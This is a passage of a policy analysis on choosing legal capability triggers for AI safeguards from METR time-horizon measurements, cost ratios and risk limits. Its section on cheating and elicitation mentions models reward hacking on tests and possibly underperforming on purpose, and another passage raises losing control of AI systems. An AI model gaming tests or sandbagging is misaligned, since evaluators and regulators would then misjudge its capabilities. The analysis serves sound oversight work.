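When the detection rate is a constant $k$, the integral is $k$ times the distance past the trigger. Suppose distance is measured in doublings of the time horizon and $k$ is 1. The chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is 37% one doubling past the trigger and 5% three doublings past it. A three-doubling buffer would therefore leave a 5% risk of reaching the hazardous horizon with the crossing still undetected, and in many of the other cases detection would come too late for a six-month response.

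Bova and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented numbers. Their scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak set with a quarter of the detection rate. The strong set detects the threshold crossing after half a time step on average, and the weak set after one and a half. Even the weak set misses the crossing altogether less than 10% of the time, because it covers the whole scale.

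They then reduce the detection rate to almost nothing above level 6, as might happen if no one funded harder tests. The strong set still misses only about 10% of crossings, but the weak set misses 40%. Raising the threshold into the poorly tested region makes both sets miss more than 80%. By their formula, lowering it from 5 to 3 would reduce the weak set's misses from about 40% to 15%.

METR's suite has a similar gap, with few tasks longer than eight hours. It has plenty of tasks around a 5-hour trigger but few around an 84-hour one. This is a reason to set a low trigger, independent of response times and where the hazard lies.

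The model can't be used to decide how low to set the threshold, however, because Bova and colleagues exclude false positives and include no penalty for acting early, so a lower threshold always looks better. They also say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. They advise dividing a testing budget between the levels that current AI models are reaching and more severe ones. A regulator that tested only whether models had crossed a distant threshold would not see them approaching it, and might cut spending on tests just before it needed them.

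A harder problem is that a dangerous capability may appear before the trigger is met. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that buffers in company safety policies depend on weaker "precursor" capabilities appearing, and being detected, well before the dangerous ones. If the gap is smaller than the company expects, the dangerous capability could arrive between two scheduled evaluations. A larger buffer or more frequent testing would reduce that risk. But a single technical advance could also produce both capabilities at once, and then no buffer would give any warning. If the chance of this is 5% or more, no trigger can keep the total risk below 5%, and the legislature needs some safeguards that do not depend on a trigger.

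Barnett and Thiergart also stress that a test shows only the least that a model can do. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. Errors of this kind always understate what a model can do, so they don't belong in the standard deviation. If better software would typically double a model's measured horizon, the legislature should add a whole doubling to the buffer. Treating the understatement as one more random error would add only 0.4 of a doubling.

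### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

The newsvendor rule calculates the accepted risk from a ratio of costs. A legislature could instead choose the risk directly, as regulators do in other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

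*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using limits like these to set triggers for AI. The regulator first decides how much risk of a specified harm it will accept. It then maps how a model could cause that harm and estimates the capability at which the risk would pass the limit. That capability becomes the trigger, and the same analysis indicates which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

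For example, a legislature might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that late safeguards allow automated research to cause a catastrophe. If its experts think a late safeguard would lead to a catastrophe 2% of the time, the legislature can accept a 0.001/0.02, or 5%, chance that the safeguard is late, which gives the margin of 3.4 doublings in the earlier example. If the experts think a late safeguard would lead to a catastrophe 20% of the time, the acceptable chance of lateness falls to 0.5% and the margin grows to 5.3 doublings.

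A tenfold disagreement about the danger thus changes the trigger by a factor of almost four, and disagreements of that size are likely. Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low ones. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform capability triggers without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on the triggers in day-to-day decisions, because capabilities are easier to test than risks.

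Their method adds a public record of the reasoning. A statute that specifies only a 5-hour trigger gives a court or a later legislature no way to tell whether the number is still right. If the statute also records the accepted risk and the estimates behind the trigger, a regulator can recalculate it when the evidence changes. Setting the risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model ready, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, since the public bears much of the risk.

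### The dispute over precaution

The mildest form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a possible harm. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects these stronger versions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that they forbid every option, because both regulating and doing nothing create risks.

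The objection applies to AI safeguards. An obligation that slows a model's release also delays the model's benefits, such as finding treatments or repairing insecure software. It may favor developers in countries with no such law, and it takes safety staff away from existing dangers. A legislature that followed the strong principle would have to prevent these harms too, so it could neither impose the obligation nor omit it.

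The newsvendor rule avoids this contradiction because $c_e$ includes the harms of acting early. If those harms are large, the ratio falls and the trigger rises. Sunstein's point still applies to anyone who counts only compliance costs. A safeguard that costs developers $100 million a month and delays medical advances worth $900 million a month has a $c_e$ of $1 billion a month. In the earlier example, that would reduce the ratio from 20 to 2 and the buffer from five doublings to 2.6.

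Sunstein also supplied much of the case for precaution in extreme circumstances. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against worst cases on three grounds:

- People sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later.
- For some dangers nobody can assign probabilities at all.

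The newsvendor rule already accounts for the expected value of a large loss, provided the legislature estimates that loss honestly. Political delay is better treated as part of the response time, since a trigger that leads to months of argument needs a larger buffer. Missing probabilities are a more serious problem, because the rule cannot work without $F(s)$. If they are missing, a legislature could choose the lowest hazardous horizon that its experts find credible and work back from there to the trigger.

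Even extreme stakes do not justify an unlimited buffer. Suppose a month of unprotected danger is a million times as bad as a month of early safeguards. The formula then gives a buffer of 11.5 doublings and a trigger of about three and a half minutes, GPT-4's time horizon. The bell curve assigns a small probability to a hazard at that level, but experience has since ruled it out, because GPT-4 has been in use since 2023 and did not automate AI research.

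More generally, if everyone agrees that models with 12-hour horizons cannot automate research, a six-month response at the fast pace never requires a trigger below 3.8 hours, whatever the cost ratio, apart from an allowance for lag and measurement error. The defensible trigger rises as models pass each level without harm. This inference is safe only if someone has checked what those models can do when developers make full use of them.

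Irreversible harms are another reason to act before the evidence is complete. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they do not know how large or likely it is. In finance, an option is the right to make a purchase later at a price fixed now, and it is valuable because the holder can wait for more information before deciding. A law can create a similar option by requiring preparation before it requires the full safeguard.

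For instance, developers might have to design a secure facility and reserve the equipment at a low trigger, so that the remaining work takes two months instead of six. By the time the second decision is due, research might have reduced the uncertainty about the hazard from two doublings to one. The buffer for the remaining, expensive work would then shrink from about 5 doublings to 2.4, and its trigger would rise from 5 hours to about 31 hours. If the danger turned out to be further away than expected, developers would have paid only for the preparation.

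The argument from irreversibility needs care, because precaution can cause irreversible losses too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. A developer cannot recover the money it spent on an unnecessary facility, and patients cannot get back the months they waited for a delayed treatment. The case for the option rests on a difference in scale. A society can absorb a year of wasted compliance, but it might be unable to regain control of AI systems that people no longer understand.

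### If nobody can supply the cost ratio

Critics of the whole approach can object that nobody knows how the loss from starting obligations too late compares with the loss from starting them too early. The first depends on the probability and severity of an unprecedented event, and the second includes delays to benefits, which people don't notice. Koessler and colleagues add that the trade-offs involve values as well as facts, because a regulator has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the expense of safeguards should count.

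Any trigger implies a ratio, even if legislators refuse to name one. Under the worked example's assumptions, a one-doubling buffer leaves a 63% chance that the safeguard is late. A legislature could defend that only if it believed that a month of unprotected danger is about 0.6 times as bad as a month of early safeguards. A three-doubling buffer implies a ratio of about 3, and a five-doubling buffer implies about 18. Legislators who cannot estimate a ratio directly may still be able to say that 0.6 is far too low.

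They also don't need an exact figure. The table gives the buffer in doublings for a range of ratios and levels of uncertainty about the hazardous horizon, assuming, as before, that the response takes six months, horizons double every 3.6 months, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Late cost ÷ early cost | Accepted risk | Hazard uncertain by 1 doubling | By 2 doublings | By 3 doublings |
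|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 8.0 | 11.1 |

In the middle column, if one expert puts the ratio at 20 and another puts it at 100, their buffers differ by 1.4 doublings, with triggers at 5 hours and 2 hours. That difference matters, but it is much smaller than their fivefold disagreement about the ratio. Increasing the uncertainty from two doublings to three changes the buffer by about as much. If being early is as bad as being late, uncertainty does not affect the buffer.

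The bottom row is less reliable than the others because it depends on events with a probability of one in a thousand, and nobody has the evidence to say how quickly the probability falls as the hazardous horizon gets lower. Using a distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) barely changes the buffer at a ratio of 20, from 5.1 doublings to 4.8, but increases it from 8.0 to 12.1 at a ratio of 1,000. For the most extreme stakes, evidence about which models are definitely harmless is a better guide than the formula.

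### Cheap duties and costly ones

Because the ratio includes the cost of the safeguard, different duties call for different buffers. A law might contain three: sending regular reports to the regulator, protecting model files against theft, and halting the use of a model in its developer's own research. With invented costs and response times, and the same uncertainty of two doublings about the hazard, the rule gives these triggers:

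| Duty | Response time | Late cost ÷ early cost | Buffer (doublings) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | 1 month | 1,000 | 6.6 | 1.7 hours |
| Protecting model files | 6 months | 20 | 5.1 | 5 hours |
| Halting internal use | none | 5 | 2.0 | 42 hours |

Reporting is such a light burden that years of unnecessary reports would do less harm than a short period without information, so it can start early. A halt stops valuable work from the day it begins, but it also takes effect at once, so the legislature can wait until the danger is much more likely before requiring one. A single trigger for all three duties would either impose a halt while models were still far from dangerous or leave the regulator without reports when it most needed them.

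A duty justifies a large buffer only if it prevents harm. The late cost in the table is the harm that the particular duty would have averted. A report that no official reads averts no harm, so its ratio would be zero however little it cost to write, and the legislature would do better to leave out the requirement.

Slow safeguards can reverse the order in which duties begin. If protecting model files took 12 months instead of six, the buffer for that duty would grow to 6.8 doublings and the trigger would fall to a time horizon of about an hour and a half. Developers would then have to start work on security slightly before they sent their first report.

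## Benchmark studies of how long and how fast horizons grow

All these triggers rely on measurements of how quickly horizons double and how long a particular model's horizon is. METR's estimate of the doubling time has a margin of about a month in either direction. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, which is wider than a three-doubling buffer.

### From seven months per doubling to 3.6

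*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the original version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gave METR's first estimate, that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR replaced the 170 tasks used for that estimate with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53 others, generally because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been so far behind the leading models at release that new results would hardly have affected the trend.

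| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | not given |

The estimated doubling time depends on the period as well as the tasks. On the original suite, starting in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens it by a month, and switching to the new suite shortens it by another. The new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, which makes the trend steeper. If a law needs 12 months of warning before horizons reach 167 hours, the change of suite alone would lower the trigger from 36 hours to 24.

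The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but this is weak reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one. METR thinks that the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the originals and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different trends.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the doubling time to 3.6 months, or about 110 days, compared with 4.3 months in January. The update is better evidence that the fast pace has continued than that it has increased, because 110 days is within January's interval and between January's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

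*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, offers some independent support for a speed-up. It found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have trained their models intensively in both fields, where software can check answers automatically. The study found no comparable acceleration on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If automated research depends on skills outside programming and mathematics, a doubling time taken from METR's tasks may overstate how fast the danger is approaching.

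### The update of November 2026

METR's older task suite could not measure much further progress by the leading models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

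*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the leading models have passed the three-doubling trigger of 21 hours in the running example and have almost reached the two-doubling trigger of 42. They would be about two doublings short of 167 hours, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months per doubling, so a legislature that adopted 167 hours as the hazardous horizon now could no longer get 12 months of warning from any trigger.

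A 40-hour horizon fits the earlier measurements fairly well. It is 1.7 doublings above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or about six months of growth at the November pace. In January 2026, Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast for the end of the year was also about 40 hours, but by March Cotra expected 100 hours, well above this horizon. METR doesn't measure every model, so a stronger one may already exist.

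Most of the human times behind the new figure are estimates. METR had already found in the older suite that experts' guesses can be far off, so the longer tasks extend the scale without making it much more exact. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon should probably be described no more precisely than "a working week".

The new open-ended tasks gave weaker results. In one, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. METR rated it "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

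These tasks resemble parts of research that the rest of METR's suite leaves out. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that pass a check. The method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Models could therefore reach 167 hours on checkable tasks and still be unable to run a research programme, as in the earlier example of a false alarm.

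There are too few judgement tasks to say how fast models are improving at them. One model went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, which shows some improvement but isn't enough to estimate a doubling time. A legislature therefore can't assume that judgement will lag behind for long, or calculate a trigger from the judgement scores.

### How far off a single estimate can be

METR calculates its confidence intervals by estimating how much the horizon would vary with different tasks. It draws groups of related tasks at random from the suite, so that some groups can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each group and attempts at each task in the same way, fits the curve again and records the horizon. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

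| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

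METR's estimates are most precise for models whose horizons fall in the middle of the suite's range, where many tasks are neither trivial nor impossible for the model. They become less precise as a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks. Adding harder tasks helps temporarily. On the original suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon, and the new suite cut this to 2.3 times. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and the upper end of its interval was 5.5 times its estimate.

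The decision formula given earlier assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings for measurement error. That is about right for Claude Opus 4.5, but an interval of 3.6 doublings implies about 0.9. The danger for a regulator is underestimating a model's capability, so the upper half of the interval matters most, and that half alone implies a standard deviation of about 1.25. Using that figure raises the margin for uncertainty from 3.4 doublings to 3.9, so the trigger for a leading model should be about half a doubling lower than the formula gave.

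Those intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of method. In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated its horizons using several other methods that seemed just as reasonable. The table shows how these methods change the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. For three of them, the estimates come from applying METR's percentages for recent models to the published horizon of 12 hours.

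| Change in method | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | about 8 hours (5 to 12) |
| Use a different curve | as low as 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

A four-doubling trigger would be at 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is above that by METR's published method but below it by most of the others, so its developer could reasonably argue that the obligation had not begun.

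The largest drop, 0.7 doublings, occurs when METR leaves out the public tasks. Almost all of it comes from four machine-learning tasks out of 228. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at these four between 0% and 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100% of the time. Such a jump could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers in training, but METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the four, and the model is unusually good at this type of task in general.

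The correction for noisy human times is needed because the noise lengthens the horizons of the leading models in particular. METR compared the times of different people on the same task and found that 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For experts' estimates, 80% fell within a factor of four, so a task that an expert puts at eight hours has a one-in-five chance of really taking less than two hours or more than 32. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, and a model that completes them gets credit for more hours than it should.

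METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Ignoring failed human attempts makes horizon estimates too low. METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded, and slower people are more likely to give up or run out of time. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put Claude Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours. That increase is about half a doubling, roughly the size of the decrease from METR's central correction for noise. The two errors may roughly cancel, in which case a regulator that corrected only one would make its estimates worse. ErnestScribbler also found that intervals widen by 14% once they include the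 uncertainty in the human times.

### Why the trend is firmer than any one point on it

METR can estimate the doubling time quite well even when it is unsure whether a model's horizon is 6 hours or 24, because the trend covers so many doublings. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or 4.6 months each. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was actually 24 hours, there were 8.7 doublings of 4.0 months each. If it was 6 hours, there were 6.7 doublings of 5.2 months each. A factor-of-two error in the latest horizon therefore changes the estimated doubling time by about 15% at most. METR's own fit also uses the models in between, whose errors partly offset one another.

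Errors that affect every model equally do not change how fast horizons grow. If more experienced people would have needed half as long for every task, all the horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. This is why ErnestScribbler could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The choice of curve matters little to the trend for a similar reason. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce exponential growth.

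Measurement errors could mislead a regulator about the pace of growth only if they get larger or smaller as tasks get longer. METR's alternative curves are a mild example, since they reduce recent horizons more than old ones. Reducing only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% would lengthen the doubling time calculated above from 4.6 months to 5.0. ErnestScribbler describes another possible error, which nobody outside METR has the data to test. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The measured horizons of recent models would then also be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured growth.

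Doubling a task's length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others, as Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 when they reanalysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line assumption with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, that could rise at varying rates but never fall. All the AI systems shared the same spline and differed only in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian hid a fifth of the data at a time, their version predicted the hidden data better than METR's. METR had tried splines in its March note without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model and had too little data for each.

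The dates suggest that the fast growth since 2023 was not an illusion produced by easy doublings in the flat stretch found between 2 and 30 minutes. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, each doubling took about 5.6 months, and that period includes most of the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, each took about 3.3 months. Horizons grew faster after the doublings became harder, although two pairs of models are weak evidence for an exact ratio.

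Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to a straight line again, so the doublings from 5 hours to 10 and from 10 to 20 should be about equally hard. This supports counting a buffer in doublings over the range where most proposed triggers fall. But none of the 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours, so the spline has no data for the two doublings from 42 hours to 167, which a legislature cares about most.

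*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped trends to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. All four describe the existing models about equally well but diverge sharply afterwards. The doubling time is therefore a good guide to how much warning a buffer would have given so far. A regulator that relies on it for the next two years is assuming that the trend will keep its shape, which these data can't confirm.

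### Writing a trigger around imprecise measurements

The interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, matters less to a trigger than the interval for a single leading model's time horizon. To give 12 months of warning before horizons reach 167 hours, the trigger must be about 16 hours if the doubling time is 107 days and about 35 hours if it is 161 days, a difference of 1.1 doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans more than three times as many doublings. A legislature can therefore choose a sensible number of hours on the existing evidence. The harder task will be deciding later whether a given model has reached it.

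The statute has to specify which part of the interval must cross the trigger. If a regulator must be nearly certain, the obligation begins only when the lower end crosses. For intervals shaped like that of Claude Opus 4.6, and with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that happens 1.2 doublings, or about four months, after the central estimate crosses. The upper end crosses 2.5 doublings, or almost nine months, before the central estimate. The choice of a standard of proof can therefore move the start of the obligation by more than a year, even if the number of hours in the law stays the same.

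The central estimate is the simplest choice, because the decision formula already includes a margin for measurement error. Using the upper end as well would count the same uncertainty twice. Using the lower end would cancel much of the margin, and a developer could postpone its obligations by making its model harder to measure.

A law could also use the firmer trend across models. The regulator would fit a line through the horizons of the last ten or so leading models and start industry-wide duties on the date the line reaches the trigger. If each model's error were independent, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the end of the line would be uncertain by about 0.3 doublings, or one month. But the models attempt the same tasks and share some errors, so the uncertainty would be larger. The line also can't identify which company's model has crossed the trigger. It suits duties that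 fall on the whole industry, or on the regulator itself, such as hiring testers. To require a developer to protect a particular model, the regulator would still need a measurement of that model or other evidence about it.

Shared errors do less harm if the legislature measures the danger on the same scale as the trigger. Suppose researchers found that models began to automate research once they reached 100 hours on METR's suite. A trigger at 25 hours on the same suite would be two doublings lower even if METR had timed its tasks badly, because the error would affect both numbers equally. The 167-hour danger level in the running example comes from an argument about what a person can do in a month, so the same error would affect only the trigger. If METR's human times are too short by a factor of 2.3, a model that METR measures at 73 hours has a true horizon of 167 hours, and an 84-hour trigger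 comes too late.

Finally, leading models outgrew the Time Horizon 1.1 suite within four months. A statute that had set its trigger at 21 hours on that suite would have specified a level the suite couldn't measure. One remedy is to presume that a model has met the trigger once it reaches the top of the suite's reliable range, unless its developer shows otherwise. On Time Horizon 1.1, the obligation would then have started at 16 hours, about 3.4 doublings below 167 hours. The presumption would also give developers a reason to pay for longer tasks, since better measurement would be their best way to rebut it.

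### Fifty or eighty percent success

A regulator might prefer an 80% horizon because a tool that fails half the time seems unsuited to automating anything. But METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. It derives it from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope, so a result anywhere along the curve affects the whole curve. METR explained in January 2026 that a model's 80% horizon can fall if the model improves on tasks so hard that it had succeeded at only 20% of them.

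Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. Models occasionally fail at tasks that take a person one minute, perhaps through a careless slip, and METR's curve assigns such failures almost no probability. Fitting them makes the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. The March note tested this by counting Claude Opus 4.6 as successful on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

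A developer could therefore bring a model below a legal trigger set at the 50% horizon by correcting its careless mistakes, which would make the model more useful but no safer. An 80% trigger would understate the abilities of a highly capable but careless model. Using other curves largely avoids the problem. It raises the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowers their 50% horizons by up to 35%, so the 50% figure changes less. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes further and calls METR's 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off".

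The method that best predicted unseen results in the March note gives every model the same slope. Under that method, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so a regulator can calculate one from the other, and the choice between them changes the number in the statute without adding information about the model. METR also reports that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. The trigger and the hazardous horizon do need to use the same success rate, because a model with an 80% horizon of 21 hours would already have a 50% horizon of 84 hours or more.

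*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is another reason to be cautious about the higher rate.

Some dangers call for a lower success rate instead. For example, an attacker who can tell whether a break-in has worked may need only one success in many attempts. But repetition helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. A model with an independent 50% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, but GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would not have helped with those.

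Horizons at very high success rates cannot yet be measured well. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes human completion times hard to measure reliably. A single broken task could also change the result substantially. METR expects horizons at such rates to follow a similar trend, but a statute that required a 99% success rate would depend on extrapolating from the 50% and 80% figures.

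### Cheating and weak elicitation

METR searches for reward hacking, or cheating on its tests, using language models, keywords and manual review. If it missed many runs that involved cheating, the measured horizon would be too long and legal obligations might begin early.

Counting every such run as a failure could understate the horizon, because a model that cheated on a 20-hour task may or may not have been able to complete it honestly. Scoring cheating as failure gives a horizon closer to a lower limit, and scoring it as success gives one closer to an upper limit. A regulator should ask for both. If they fall on opposite sides of the trigger, more runs on tasks that the testers have repaired would be more informative than arguing about the scoring rule. A model that often cheats may also be harder to supervise in a laboratory, and the horizon doesn't measure that risk.

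Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, as in the GPT-4 Turbo example. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability. After the evaluation, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to work with.

METR's change of testing software in January 2026 gives an idea of how much the software affects results among competent testers. METR ran five models on the same original tasks with its own system, Vivaria, and with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

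| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Neither system was consistently better. The largest differences are about 0.6 doublings for GPT-4o and 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this is chance, since models' results vary between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria when METR compared results task by task. On the new suite, horizons differed very little for the three models that METR tested with both systems. Careful testers can therefore expect to agree to within about half a doubling. A hurried test, or one by a developer that would prefer a low result, could understate the horizon by much more.

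Models might also underperform on purpose, and a test that failed to detect this would give too short a horizon by an unknown amount.

Weak elicitation can only shorten a measured horizon, so a statute could use the highest result that any qualified tester obtains. A developer that had reported 60 hours would be over an 84-hour trigger if an outside laboratory with better tools reached 90. But the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, even when all the testers are equally skilled. With three independent tests and a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest would be about 0.4 doublings above the true value on average. At 3.6 months per doubling, the obligation would begin about six weeks early, which is acceptable if the alternative is to rely on the developer's own test.

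## Observations of AI doing research and the location of the hazardous horizon

Careful testers may disagree about a model's time horizon by half a doubling, but estimates of the horizon at which AI research becomes automatable differ by far more. The decision formula was based on the assumption that the running example's figure of 167 hours was probably right to within two doublings. Forecasts and companies' records of AI at work give some idea of whether that margin is wide enough.

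### Horizons implied by forecasts

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, associates the danger with AI that can match human researchers on challenging projects lasting months. Two to six working months is about 330 to 1,000 hours, or 1 to 2.6 doublings above 167 hours (one working month).

AI 2027, a scenario that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, implies a much longer horizon. In Naam's summary, AI completes tasks in 2027 that take people years, and the scenario has AI taking over coding that same year. Two working years is about 4,000 hours, which is 4.6 doublings above 167 hours. The scenario's horizons also assume 80% success, so the matching 50% horizon would be at least two doublings higher. Models in the scenario may have longer horizons than they need to automate coding, so the implied horizon is closer to an upper limit than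 a central estimate.

The scenario's time horizons have so far been longer than the measured ones. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, one commenter read an 80% horizon of four hours off the scenario's curve for the end of 2025. The longest 50% horizon that METR measured for a model released that year was about six and a half hours, for GPT-5.2. That corresponds to an 80% horizon of 65 to 100 minutes, one to two doublings short of four hours. Yet Mowshowitz puts the speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026 several months ahead of the scenario. If both comparisons are right, research began to accelerate at a shorter horizon than in the scenario.

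Other forecasts give only a date, which can be converted to a horizon if the pace of growth is known. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, the working week reported for the leading models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures gives the first two rows. The third row is the target in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

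| Forecast or target | Date | Horizon by then, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads Anthropic's research | mid-2027 | 154 hours | 80 hours |
| Research is nearly fully automated | end of 2027 | 490 hours | 145 hours |
| OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 870 hours | 195 hours |

The implied horizons run from 80 to 870 hours, a range of 3.4 doublings, and correspond to three different degrees of automation. All three also correspond to fairly early dates. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives only about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automated research by late 2027, while the bell curve used earlier gives a 78% chance that the hazardous horizon is below 490 hours. DeepMind may be behind its rivals or set its thresholds higher, but the forecast is some evidence that 167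 hours is too low for full automation.

### OpenAI's record of delegated research tasks

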